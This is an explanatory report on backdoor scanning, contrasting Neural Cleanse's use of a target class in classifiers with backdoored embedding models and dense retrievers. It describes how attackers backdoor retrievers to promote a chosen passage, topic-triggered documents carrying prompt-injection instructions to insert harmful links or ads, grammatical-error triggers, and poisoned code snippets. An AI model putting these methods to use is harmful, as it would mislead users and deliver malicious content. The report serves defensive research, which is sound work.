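# Why backdoor scanners built for classifiers find no target class in embedding models and retrievers

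## What are backdoors, embedding models and dense retrievers?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a patch of pixels, a word, a kind of grammatical mistake or a topic. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor, and researchers have built scanners that examine a model before it is used. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) presented an early scanner for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. The scanner checks, for each class, whether some small trigger makes the model assign every input to that class.

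Many systems that find documents for search engines and chatbots use embedding models, which have no list of classes. An embedding model returns a vector, a row of numbers, and the search system ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* that older scanners have no classes to go through when an image model has no labels. Most experiments on the problem have also used image models, and only a few have used text retrievers.

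### Classifiers and embedding models

A classifier scores every label on a list that its makers fixed before training. In *BadNets*, the paper that introduced the backdoor threat, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) write the classifier as a function from $\mathbb{R}^N$ to $\mathbb{R}^M$. For an image, $N$ pixel values go in and $M$ probabilities come out, one per class, and the class with the highest probability is the answer. For handwritten digits, $M$ is 10. Wang and colleagues also worked with a traffic-sign model with 43 classes and face recognisers with up to 2,622. Anyone who has the model can count its classes, because the last layer has one output for each.

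An embedding model, or encoder, turns an input into a fixed-length vector (the embedding) and places inputs with similar meanings near each other. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's open text model of the same name, which passes text through a 24-layer transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. The transformer produces one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), and the model averages these vectors and projects the average to 768 numbers. The models in *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) return between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, depending on their size.

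Those 768 numbers are not 768 classes, because no position in the vector has a name and none is selected as the model's prediction. Schechter Vera and colleagues trained their model so that a user can cut the vector down to 128 numbers and still search with it, whereas removing the same five sixths of a classifier's outputs would remove five sixths of its classes.

A single embedding says little until one compares it with another. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

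$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

### Contrastive training

Most retrieval models learn to place their vectors through contrastive training, which *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls the dominant recipe. The training data consist of pairs: a query, and a document that answers it (the query's positive). The trainer takes a batch of $B$ pairs, embeds all the texts and computes the similarity of every query to every document. Each query then has one right document and $B-1$ wrong ones, which are simply the right documents of the other queries. In its basic form the loss that training tries to lower is

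$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{s(q_i,d_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{s(q_i,d_j)/\tau}}$$

where $q_i$ is a query, $d_i$ its positive document, $s$ the similarity and $\tau$ a constant called the temperature. The fraction is the share of the total that goes to the right document. Training can increase that share by turning the query's vector towards its own document or away from the others.

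The temperature controls how much a small difference in similarity affects the loss. Suppose a query has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to its own document and of 0.5 and 0.3 to two others. At a temperature of 1, the right document's share is 38%, because the exponentials of such close values are nearly equal. At 0.02, the value in *Giga-Embeddings* (2026), its share is more than 99%. If the first two documents swapped scores at that temperature, its share would drop below 1% and the loss for that query would rise from almost 0 to about 5.

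Training in batches lets a model use the passages paired with other questions as wrong answers, or negatives, with little extra computation. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, trained with 128 questions at a time, so each question had 127 of these negatives. They also gave each question one harder negative, a passage that shared most of the question's words but did not contain the answer. Later models refine this method. Zhang and colleagues ignore any negative that scores more than 0.1 above the positive, since it may well be a right answer that nobody marked. *Giga-Embeddings* stops using the batch's other documents after the first stage of training and gives each query an explicit group of eight candidates.

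This loss has the same form as a classifier's. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which named it InfoNCE, describes it as the cross-entropy of picking out the one positive sample among $N$. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019), which works with images, likewise describes it as the loss of a classifier with $K+1$ classes, one for the right candidate and one for each of the $K$ wrong ones.

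While an embedding model trains, the documents in the current batch act as its classes. They change with each batch, and the finished model contains no list of them. By contrast, a classifier's classes are part of the network. The digit recogniser of Gu and colleagues, for example, ends in a layer with ten outputs, and the weights behind each output come with the model. An embedding model has no such weights for each document, so computing a document's contrastive score requires having the document and running it through the encoder.

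### Dense retrievers

A dense retriever uses embeddings to search a collection of documents, the corpus. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, give the scoring rule in its general form:

$$s(x,d) = \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x),\,g(d)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the query encoder, $g$ is the document encoder, and sim is either cosine similarity or the inner product, which are equal for vectors of length 1. The retriever returns the $K$ documents with the highest scores, called the top-K. The encoders may be two separate networks or one network given different instructions for queries and documents.

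Karpukhin and colleagues built a system whose design later dense retrievers followed. They split the English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and ran them all through the document encoder in advance. When a question arrives, the system encodes only the question and then searches for the nearest stored vectors, typically 20 to 100 of them. Such a system can match a question about the "bad guy" in a film to a passage that mentions a villain, which keyword search tends to miss. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for the standard keyword method.

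Two features of this design matter for backdoors. First, users see only the highest-ranked documents. A document that climbs from place 5,000 to place 30 has become much more similar to the query, but a user who is shown ten results still won't see it. Second, the possible results come from the corpus, which the operator chooses and can replace without changing the model. The same query vector can return a medical article from one corpus and a court ruling from another.

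The top-K documents often go to a language model. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system adds the text of the retrieved documents to the user's question and a language model writes the answer from both. When no retrieved document contained the answer to a question from the Natural Questions dataset, their system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time, using what the language model had learned in training. That model had 400 million parameters, and a current one would presumably do much better without retrieval, but people add a retriever to supply what the language model does not know.

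### Backdoors and triggers

Wang and colleagues illustrate a simple backdoor that makes a classifier label handwritten digits as 4. The attacker picks a trigger, here a white square in the bottom right corner of the image, and a target class, here the label 4. They add the square to a random subset of the training images, change those images' labels to 4, and train the classifier on the modified and unmodified images together. The trained classifier labels an ordinary 7 correctly but labels a 7 with the white square as a 4. The square is a universal trigger because it works on almost any image.

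Wang and colleagues ran this attack with a randomly chosen target digit and a square of 4 by 4 pixels. The attack success rate, which is the share of images with the square that the model assigned to the target class, was 99.90%. Accuracy on clean digits was 98.54%, against 98.88% for a model without the backdoor, so a user who tested the model only on clean images would have no reason to reject it. Gu and colleagues had found the same with their own digit models, and they showed that the trigger can be a physical object. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, their backdoored traffic-sign detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

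Even an attack on a classifier doesn't need a single target class. Gu and colleagues also trained a traffic-sign model to give triggered signs a random wrong label. Its accuracy was 86.4% on clean signs and 1.3% on signs with the trigger. This report therefore uses "attack target" to mean whatever the attacker wants triggered inputs to lead to, which may be a class, a document, a region of embedding space, or any wrong output.

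### Corpus poisoning and adversarial examples

An attacker can also mislead a retriever without changing the model, by planting documents in the collection it searches. This is called corpus poisoning. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), Zhong, Huang and colleagues started from a random passage and replaced its tokens one at a time over 5,000 steps, choosing replacements that raised its average similarity to a set of training queries. The finished passages are mostly gibberish, but they lie close to many queries at once. On Contriever, a retriever that proved unusually vulnerable, 50 passages built from Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions in a financial collection. Against a retriever trained on Natural Questions itself, 50 passages reached 18.8% of that set's test questions. The attack assumes access to a complete set of training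 queries, as *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) notes.

In such a case the fault is in the documents, not the retriever's weights. Deleting the planted passages fixes it, and changing the retriever would probably help too, since Zhong and colleagues found that passages built against one model almost never worked against another. A backdoored retriever has the fault in its weights, so it carries the fault into whatever corpus the victim indexes, even if every document is genuine. Xu and colleagues argue that backdooring the retriever is often more practical for an attacker. An attacker who wants to mislead a search system over published scientific papers, for example, can easily obtain the same papers but cannot edit the victim's copy. The two methods can also be combined, and some retriever backdoors are designed to promote passages that the attacker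 has planted.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the model or the corpus. Gu and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples, which exploit bugs in a model nobody sabotaged, from backdoors, which someone has trained into the model. Wang and colleagues distinguish them by reach, saying that an adversarial change works only on the image it was made for, whereas a trigger works on any image. That distinction doesn't always hold, because Gu and colleagues mention earlier research that found universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that make a clean model misread many different images.

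That makes a scanner's work harder, though, because the finished weights do not record anyone's intentions. If the scanner finds a small change that misdirects many inputs, the change may be a trigger or an ordinary weakness of the model. The scanner needs a standard of what is normal to tell the two apart.

### The defender's position

The defender has downloaded a trained encoder, called a checkpoint, and wants to know whether it is safe to use. This situation is common because training a retriever is expensive and good ones are free. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, released the Qwen3 models under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Further training on clean data doesn't always remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored American traffic-sign model on Swedish signs, the old trigger still lowered its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%.

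The defender has the weights, so they can run any input through the encoder as often as they like and compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would move the embedding. They also have some clean inputs, such as ordinary images or, for a text retriever, ordinary queries and documents. They do not know the trigger, the attack target, or whether the encoder has a backdoor at all.

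Wang and colleagues make much the same assumptions for a classifier, except that their defender's clean samples are correctly labeled. Feng and colleagues assume a defender with no labels and at most a small part of the encoder's training data.

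## What does Neural Cleanse use the target class for?

Neural Cleanse, a scanner built by Wang and colleagues, searches for the smallest trigger that makes the model assign images from all other classes to a given class, and repeats this for every class. If one class needs a much smaller trigger than the rest, the scanner reports that class as the target of a backdoor. This kind of search is called trigger inversion because it works backwards from a suspected behaviour to the input that would cause it.

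### A shortcut into one class

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. Normally, you have to change much of a yield sign before a classifier labels it a stop sign. A backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class's region, so changing a few pixels is enough to move an image there from anywhere in the space.

Wang and colleagues put this idea into two observations. Let $|T_t|$ be the size of the attacker's trigger for target class $t$, and let $\delta_{i\to t}$ be the smallest change that makes the classifier assign all images of class $i$ to class $t$. Observation 1 is

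$$\delta_{i\to t} \le |T_t|$$

The trigger is itself a change that does the job, so the smallest such change can't be larger than the trigger. Since the trigger works on images of every class, the same limit applies to $\delta_{\forall\to t}$, the smallest change that sends all images to $t$. Observation 2 compares this quantity with its value for the other classes:

$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i\ne t}\,\delta_{\forall\to i}$$

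The sign $\ll$ means "much smaller than". This second step doesn't follow from the first. It rests on Wang and colleagues' assumption that attackers will keep their triggers small to avoid notice and leave most classes untargeted. If so, a defender who measured $\delta_{\forall\to i}$ for every class would find one abnormally low value, that of the target class.

### The search for a trigger

Neural Cleanse estimates these smallest changes by optimisation. It describes a trigger in two parts: a pattern $\Delta$, which holds the trigger's colours, and a mask $m$, which controls how far the pattern replaces the original image at each pixel. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ and the colour channel $c$, the triggered image $x'$ is

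$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, 1 replaces it completely, and 0.25 mixes in a quarter of the pattern's colour. The earlier attacks that Wang and colleagues studied used only 0 and 1. The scanner also allows values in between so that it can adjust the mask using gradients.

For a candidate class $y_t$, the scanner then solves

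$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

where $X$ is the set of clean images, $A$ applies the trigger and $f$ is the classifier. The loss $\ell$ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to $y_t$. It is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.01 when it is 99%, so lowering it pushes the images towards the candidate class. The second term contains the mask's L1 norm $|m|$, which is the sum of the mask's values. For a mask of zeros and ones, that is simply the number of pixels the trigger covers.

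Without the second term, the search would be of little use to the defender, because it could cover the whole image with a typical picture of the candidate class, and this would work for any class of any model. The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each pixel the trigger uses. Neural Cleanse adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the trigger shrinks while still sending more than 99% of the clean images to the candidate class. It then records the norm and repeats the search for the next class, producing $N$ triggers for a model with $N$ classes.

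The trigger that Neural Cleanse finds may differ from the attacker's. In the backdoored digit model, the attacker's white square had a norm of 16, and the search found a trigger of norm 12.00 in the same corner. In one face recogniser that another team had backdoored, the attacker's trigger had a norm of 3,481. The search found one of norm 311 in a different part of the image, and it was still more than 97.5% effective. This difference does not hinder detection, because Observation 1 only requires the smallest trigger to be no larger than the attacker's.

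### The anomaly index

The scanner now has one norm per class and must decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. It uses the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. One takes the median of all the norms, computes how far each norm lies from it, and takes the median of those distances. If $s_i$ is the norm for class $i$ and $\tilde{s}$ is the median norm, the anomaly index of a class with a small trigger is

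$$a_i = \frac{\tilde{s} - s_i}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{median}_j\,|s_j - \tilde{s}|}$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the norms follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues flag a class when its index exceeds 2. Under the same assumption, they interpret this as a probability above 95% that the class is an outlier. They ignore unusually large triggers because a large trigger means the class is hard to reach, which is not evidence of a shortcut.

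The code that Wang and colleagues released comes with a backdoored traffic-sign model and the scanner's output for it. The median norm over the model's 43 classes is 64.47, and the scaled deviation (the whole denominator above) is 13.24. Label 33 has a trigger of norm 16.12. Its index is therefore

$$a_{33} = \frac{64.47 - 16.12}{13.24} = \frac{48.35}{13.24} \approx 3.65$$

For this model, an index of 2 corresponds to a norm of $64.47 - 2 \times 13.24 = 37.99$, and label 33 is the only class with a norm below that. The images have $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ pixels, so a typical class needs a trigger that covers about 6% of the image, and label 33 needs one that covers less than 2%.

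### The tests of 2019

Wang and colleagues tried the scanner on six backdoored models and a clean version of each. They had backdoored the digit and traffic-sign models and two face recognisers themselves, using the method of Gu and colleagues. The other two were the face recognisers that another team had backdoored. The highest anomaly index was above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean one, so the threshold of 2 classified every model correctly. The separation was just as good when the search used half of the test images instead of the training images.

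The scanner was less exact about which class the attacker had chosen. In YouTube Face, a model that recognises 1,283 people, it flagged the true target class and 23 clean ones. It also flagged one clean class in another face recogniser. Both models did contain a backdoor, but the owner of the first would have had 24 suspect classes. Wang and colleagues argue that such false alarms are useful warnings, because these classes really are easier to reach than the others. Some clean classes could also be flagged by chance, especially in a model with so many. If the norms followed a normal distribution, this would happen to about 2.3% of clean classes, or 29 out of 1,283. Chance can't be the whole explanation, though, because the scanner flagged no classes in the clean version of the same model.

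Running one inversion per class is also slow. On YouTube Face, each class took 14.6 seconds on a single graphics card, so all 1,283 took 5.2 hours. The largest face recognisers took up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of the classes settles after about ten rounds of optimisation. The scanner can therefore stop early for most classes, finish the search only for the 100 most suspicious, and use another 100 random ones to estimate the normal spread. On YouTube Face this took 1.3 hours and gave almost the same index as the full scan (3.92 against 3.91), with 9 false alarms instead of 23.

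The method works less well on large triggers, as expected from Observation 2. On the traffic-sign model, it could no longer distinguish the target class from the others once the attacker's square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for the digit model and 39% for the YouTube Face model.

### Several infected classes and partial triggers

An attacker could also hide one backdoor among many. Wang and colleagues gave several classes of the traffic-sign model a separate trigger each. With more than 8 of the 43 classes infected, the anomaly index could no longer reliably identify them, because small triggers were no longer unusual. In other models, detection worked with up to 3 of the 10 digits infected, 24 of the 65 people in a smaller face model, and 375 of the 1,283 people in YouTube Face.

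In the traffic-sign model, Neural Cleanse still recovered the correct trigger for every infected class, and each of these triggers was smaller than those it found for the clean classes. A person looking through the triggers could have spotted the backdoors that the index missed.

When nine triggers led to the same class, a single run of Neural Cleanse found only one of them. Wang and colleagues retrained the model to ignore that trigger and ran the scanner again. After three rounds, each of the nine triggers worked less than 5% of the time.

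A source-specific trigger (the paper also calls such a backdoor partial) works only on images from certain classes. It might make the model classify a 7 as a 4 but have no effect on a 3. The ordinary search can miss such a trigger because it looks for one that works on all images. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a separate search for each pair of source and target class, which found a backdoor they had planted between two digits. This multiplies the running time by the number of classes, so the search on YouTube Face would take about nine months instead of 5.2 hours. They suggested a divide-and-conquer search that would multiply the running time only by the logarithm of the number of classes, but left its detailed evaluation to future work.

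### Later results

Trigger inversion became one of the main ways to scan classifiers. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a series of detection contests run by a research agency of the US intelligence community. They report that trigger inversion methods did acceptably well in more than half the rounds, but that these methods assume a small, consistent trigger and can perform poorly when several triggers lead to the same class.

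The contests also included text classifiers. Wang and colleagues had tested only images and warned that other kinds of input would need a new way to apply a trigger and a new measure of how vulnerable a class is. PICCOLO, a scanner from the contests, applies a trigger by inserting an unknown word into sample sentences. It represents the word as probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which it adjusts using gradients until the model puts the sentences in the wrong class. Its AUROC was around 90% on 3,839 models. AUROC is the probability that a scanner ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so chance is 50%. Trigger inversion can therefore work on text, at least when the model has classes to target.

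Neural Cleanse has done worse against newer attacks. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version of it on 50 classifiers built from CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in a common space. Such a classifier assigns an image to the class whose description has the most similar embedding. Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 49.5%, no better than guessing. It identified the target class in 4 of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 140 clean classes. Jindal and colleagues say it did poorly because it favors triggers that cover few pixels, but many of the attacks changed the whole image very slightly.

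Their own scanner reached 97.3%. It limits how much each pixel may change but not how many pixels change, and it scores each class by how well and how easily the search succeeds. It still runs one search per class and compares the results, so the improvement came from a different assumption about what a trigger looks like.

### Four uses of the target class

Neural Cleanse uses the target class for four separate purposes. Wang and colleagues don't distinguish them, so the division is this report's reading of the algorithm.

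| Use | What it does in the algorithm | In the traffic-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Tells the search where to push the images | Label 33 |
| List | Tells the scanner which searches to run and when to stop | The model's 43 labels |
| Comparison group | Shows how large a trigger normally is | The other labels, with norms around 64 |
| Success test | Shows whether a trigger has worked | The classifier's answer changes to label 33 |

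Neural Cleanse uses the target class $y_t$ in the cross-entropy term. The gradient of this term shows how to change the trigger so that the classifier gives $y_t$ a higher probability. Because $y_t$ is the same for all images, the search ends with one trigger that works on nearly all of them. Even in classifiers, some backdoors have no common target class. For example, Observation 2 would not apply to the random-label attack of Gu and colleagues.

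The list of classes makes the scan finite. After 43 searches, the defender of the traffic-sign model has tried every class that a universal trigger could lead to. Much of the later work on speed is about getting through the list faster. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neural Cleanse needs more than 8 days for a model with 250 classes. Reese and colleagues describe a scanner called K-Arm, which keeps choosing the class whose trigger is shrinking most promisingly, so it takes 62% to 99% less time than older scanners.

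Yu and colleagues' scanner skips the trigger search and instead checks the weights of the classifier's last layer for unusual values. This takes about a millisecond, and it detected 97.17% of more than 5,000 backdoored models. But that layer has a separate set of weights for each class, so this method also needs a list of classes. Researchers have also run Neural Cleanse on classifiers built from backdoored encoders, where the classifier supplies the list of classes that the encoder lacks.

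A trigger norm of 16 is suspicious only because the other classes need about 64. If there are enough other classes to compare against, the defender doesn't need a clean model. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) point out in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* that Neural Cleanse does not suit a classifier with two classes, such as one that sorts reviews into positive and negative, because a single other class isn't enough to establish what is normal.

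The alternative from Xiang and colleagues judges each class separately. It finds the smallest change that flips one image and checks how many other images of the same class the change also flips. In a clean model, a change made for one image usually fails on others. In a backdoored model, the smallest change is likely to resemble the trigger and to work on most of them, so Xiang and colleagues set the threshold at one half. Their method uses a target class and tests whether images reach it, but it doesn't compare classes with each other. Xu and colleagues' adaptation of Neural Cleanse to retrievers also drops the comparison between labels.

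Neural Cleanse also uses the target class to test whether a trigger works. The trigger succeeds on an image if the classifier assigns that image to the candidate class, so the defender doesn't have to decide how far the image must move for the attack to count. Neural Cleanse uses this test throughout its search to adjust $\lambda$ according to the share of images that have changed class. A high success rate alone doesn't reveal a backdoor. In one comparison by Jindal and colleagues, the trigger that Neural Cleanse built for a clean model worked on 99.64% of images, a slightly higher rate than its triggers achieved for the attacked class in four backdoored models.

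## What does a backdoored retriever aim at instead of a class?

A retriever returns a ranked list of documents, so a backdoor has to change that list. Attackers have built backdoors that promote one particular document, promote any passage with a certain property, push the right evidence out of the results, or keep a search agent searching. Whether a backdoor works depends on both the model and the documents the victim has indexed. The attacks below all target text or code retrievers, not image models.

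### The ranking condition

Suppose an attacker wants a document $d^*$ to appear whenever a query contains the trigger. Let $x'$ be the triggered query and $s$ the similarity score. A user who sees $K$ results will see $d^*$ only if

$$s(x', d^*) > s_K(x')$$

where $s_K(x')$ is the $K$-th highest score among all the other documents in the corpus. If $K$ is 3, the attacker's document may lose to the two best competitors but has to beat the third.

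The attacker controls the left side of the inequality fairly well, because they can train the model to move triggered queries towards the document. If the victim also uses the attacker's model to embed the documents, the attacker can move the document too. They have much less control over the right side, since they may not know everything the victim will index.

Only the differences between scores affect which documents a retriever returns. Xu and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every score leaves the results unchanged. A trigger that raises the similarity of the attacker's document from 0.4 to 0.7 achieves nothing if the competing documents rise from 0.5 to 0.8 at the same time.

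### An example with angles

This example uses vectors of length 1 in a plane, so a single angle describes each one. The corpus contains three documents, at 10, 40 and 120 degrees, and the attacker planted the one at 120. A clean query lies at 15 degrees. The table gives its cosine similarity to each document before and after two different triggers move it.

| Position of the query | Document at 10° | Document at 40° | Attacker's document at 120° |
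|---|---|---|---|
| 15° (clean) | 0.996 | 0.906 | −0.259 |
| 110° (first trigger) | −0.174 | 0.342 | 0.985 |
| 70° (second trigger) | 0.500 | 0.866 | 0.643 |

Suppose the user sees only the top result. The clean query retrieves the document at 10 degrees, and the first trigger retrieves the attacker's document. The second trigger has a large displacement, meaning it moves the input's embedding far, regardless of where it ends up. But after this 55-degree move, the query is still closer to the document at 40 degrees than to the attacker's, so the attack fails. The attacker's document ranks first only once the query passes 80 degrees, halfway between those two documents.

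If the user sees two results, the second trigger succeeds, because the attacker's document only has to outscore the document at 10 degrees, and it does so by 0.643 to 0.500. Whether the same model and trigger succeed therefore depends on how many results the victim chooses to show.

Without the attacker's document, the first trigger still moves the query to 110 degrees, but the top result is the document at 40 degrees, with a similarity of only 0.342. The retriever returns it anyway because it has no minimum score. Adding a genuine document at 105 degrees to the original corpus would also defeat the attack, since it would be 5 degrees from the triggered query and the attacker's document would be 10 degrees away.

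An attacker who only wants to hide the right answer has an easier task. If the right document is at 10 degrees, the trigger only has to push the query past 25 degrees, where the document at 40 degrees becomes the top result. This takes a displacement of just over 10 degrees, whereas 55 degrees was too little to retrieve the attacker's document. A scanner that measured only displacement would rank the failed attack above the successful one.

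### One existing document

The closest equivalent of a target class is a single document that all triggered queries retrieve. Xu and colleagues built such a backdoor for a search agent, a language model that searches, reads the results and decides whether to search again or answer. Their target was a Wikipedia passage about Pavia Cathedral, and the trigger was the word "author". The passage was already in the corpus, so the attacker didn't need write access, but did need to know that the victim would index the passage.

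They tested two retrievers, E5 and Contriever, on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require evidence from several documents. In each search round, the agent received the top three passages. When the question contained the trigger, the cathedral passage was among those three in every round for 99.8 to 100% of questions, and it ranked first in more than 99.7% of rounds.

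This persistence is not guaranteed, because the agent writes a new query for each round and the competing passages change with it. In this system, the retriever receives the user's original question along with the agent's latest query, which helps the attacker by keeping the trigger present every time. If the system passed on only the agent's query, the trigger would presumably often disappear after the user's question.

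The agent's answers also got much worse. Xu and colleagues measured them by F1, which scores how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, from 0 to 100. The trigger lowered F1 by 22.5 to 30.1 points compared with clean questions on the same backdoored model. Some of the wrong answers seem to have come from the promoted passage, which mentions Leonardo da Vinci. Asked which helicopter transports the US president, the agent answered "Marine One" without the trigger and "Leonardo da Vinci" with it. (This example comes from a version of the model that they had trained further to hide the backdoor.)

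The backdoored retrievers also returned the cathedral passage for 1.8 to 2.7% of questions without the trigger, whereas the original retrievers never returned it. An operator who counted how often each passage came up might notice this one appearing for unrelated questions, but they would first have to index the corpus and run ordinary questions through the retriever.

### One document for a whole topic

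The trigger can also be a query's topic. *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Clop and Teglia, 2024) backdoored a retriever so that it returned one fixed document for every query on a chosen topic. The document contained instructions for the language model that would read it. For queries about Alzheimer's disease, the instructions were to include a potentially harmful link in the answer. For queries about nutrition, they were to advertise a meal-delivery service with a coupon code.

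Clop and Teglia tested both attacks on a medical collection of 3,633 documents and on HotpotQA's collection of more than 5 million. The planted document ranked first for 97 to 100% of queries on the topic, and the size of the collection made almost no difference. They also planted documents about the topic without changing the retriever. For nutrition, one of these documents ranked first for only 14% of queries in the medical collection and 6% in HotpotQA's. On queries about other topics, the backdoored retrievers' precision was within one percentage point of that of a retriever trained on clean data.

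These figures assume that the attacker supplies both the training data and a corpus containing the document, and that the victim trains the retriever on that data. The effect on the final answers also depended on the language model. When the retriever supplied ten documents from the medical collection, Llama-3 inserted the harmful link for 95% of Alzheimer's queries, while Vicuna did so for 17%.

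A topic is a hard trigger for a scanner to search for. "Alzheimer" is at least a single word, but Clop and Teglia chose nutrition partly because no one keyword defines it. Queries about nutrition should also have similar embeddings and retrieve documents about nutrition. The backdoor changes only which of those documents comes first, so a defender who doesn't read that document may notice nothing strange.

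An attacker can narrow the trigger further, to a list of individual questions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, edited the weights of a trained retriever so that each of 100 chosen questions retrieved its own malicious passages. The attacker could insert these passages or use ones already in the corpus. The average number of malicious passages in the top five results rose from 2.65 to 4.93 on Natural Questions and from 1.87 to 4.84 on MS MARCO, another set of search queries.

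On HotpotQA, the malicious passages accounted for most of the attack's success by themselves. They filled an average of 4.72 of the top five results before anyone edited the retriever, so the edit could add at most 0.28. Still, this attack has no trigger that a defender could add to an arbitrary query. Scanners like Neural Cleanse search for one change that works on all inputs, and such a change need not exist here.

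### Passages that the attacker adds later

Other backdoors target any passage with a certain property. The attacker trains the model to match a feature of the query with that property, and can write the passages after training.

*Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses grammatical mistakes as both the trigger in the query and the feature of the passages to retrieve. The backdoored retriever works normally on correct queries, but a query with mistakes tends to retrieve passages with mistakes, whatever their subject. In one example, a user asks "How tall is the actors who plays Hagrid during Harry Potter?" and gets an advertisement for a fringe skirt. The 27 types of mistake, from wrong articles to wrong verb forms, were taken from real student essays. Users can therefore set off the backdoor by accident, without the attacker having to reach them.

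Long and colleagues put mistakes into 10,000 of the 21 million Wikipedia passages in their corpus, or 0.048%, and treated those as the attacker's. Five passages picked at random would include at least one of them about 0.24% of the time. The table shows how often at least one appeared in the backdoored retriever's top results.

| Question set | Top 5, correct queries | Top 5, queries with mistakes | Top 50, queries with mistakes |
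|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.53% | 18.92% | 46.04% |
| WebQuestions | 0.30% | 12.50% | 35.29% |
| CuratedTREC | 0.43% | 8.79% | 31.12% |
| TriviaQA | 0.79% | 41.89% | 73.49% |
| SQuAD | 1.46% | 52.22% | 74.02% |

This is much weaker than the nearly perfect promotion of a fixed document, and it depended on how the victim trained the retriever, which the attacker in this scenario does not control. On WebQuestions, the share for the top five ranged from 3% to 60%, depending on which wrong answers the victim used in training. At 60%, the attacker's passages also reached the top five for 14% of correct queries, so the backdoor was no longer well hidden.

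The more serious difficulty for a scanner is that the attacker's passages may not exist yet. A defender might scan the model in March, and the attacker might publish the passages in April on a website that the victim's system indexes. In the example with angles, a defender who tests the trigger in March can see the query move, but the document at 120 degrees isn't there to find. The attacker can also replace the passages later without changing the model. They do need some way to get text into the corpus.

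*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar attack, VenomRACG, on systems that find example code for a language model to imitate. The trigger is a common word in the programmer's request, such as "file", and the target is any code that contains a certain rare name, such as "obos". The attacker inserts that name into code with security flaws and adds the code to the collection. Each of the three trigger words tested occurred in 6 to 8% of requests.

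With only ten flawed snippets in the collection, at least one ranked in the top five for 37 to 51% of the triggered requests. Seeing the collection when choosing the snippets did not clearly help attackers. For the trigger "given", the rate was 51% for attackers who could not see it and 37% for those who could. For "file", attackers who could see it did better.

The language models did copy the flaws. GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code for 29 to 41% of the triggered requests, against 18% in an unattacked system. The snippets may not explain the whole difference, though. Li and colleagues also tested BadCode, an older attack whose snippets reached the top ten for at most 4% of requests, and GPT-4o's rate was still 21 to 26%. Compared with the BadCode rate, getting the snippets into the results still seems to increase vulnerable code, but by less.

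One retriever can also contain several backdoors of this kind. *TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gave one retriever several triggers, each with its own set of passages, so that different triggers led to different false answers. Some triggers were meaningless strings such as "cf", which only the attacker would type, and others were ordinary phrases such as "Can you tell me?". On Natural Questions, four language models gave exactly the attacker's answer to between 76.5% and 90% of questions with the meaningless strings. The ordinary phrases worked about as well, at 83.5% to 89%. These figures measure the final answer, so they depend both on the retriever returning the attacker's passages and on the language model repeating the false answer in them.

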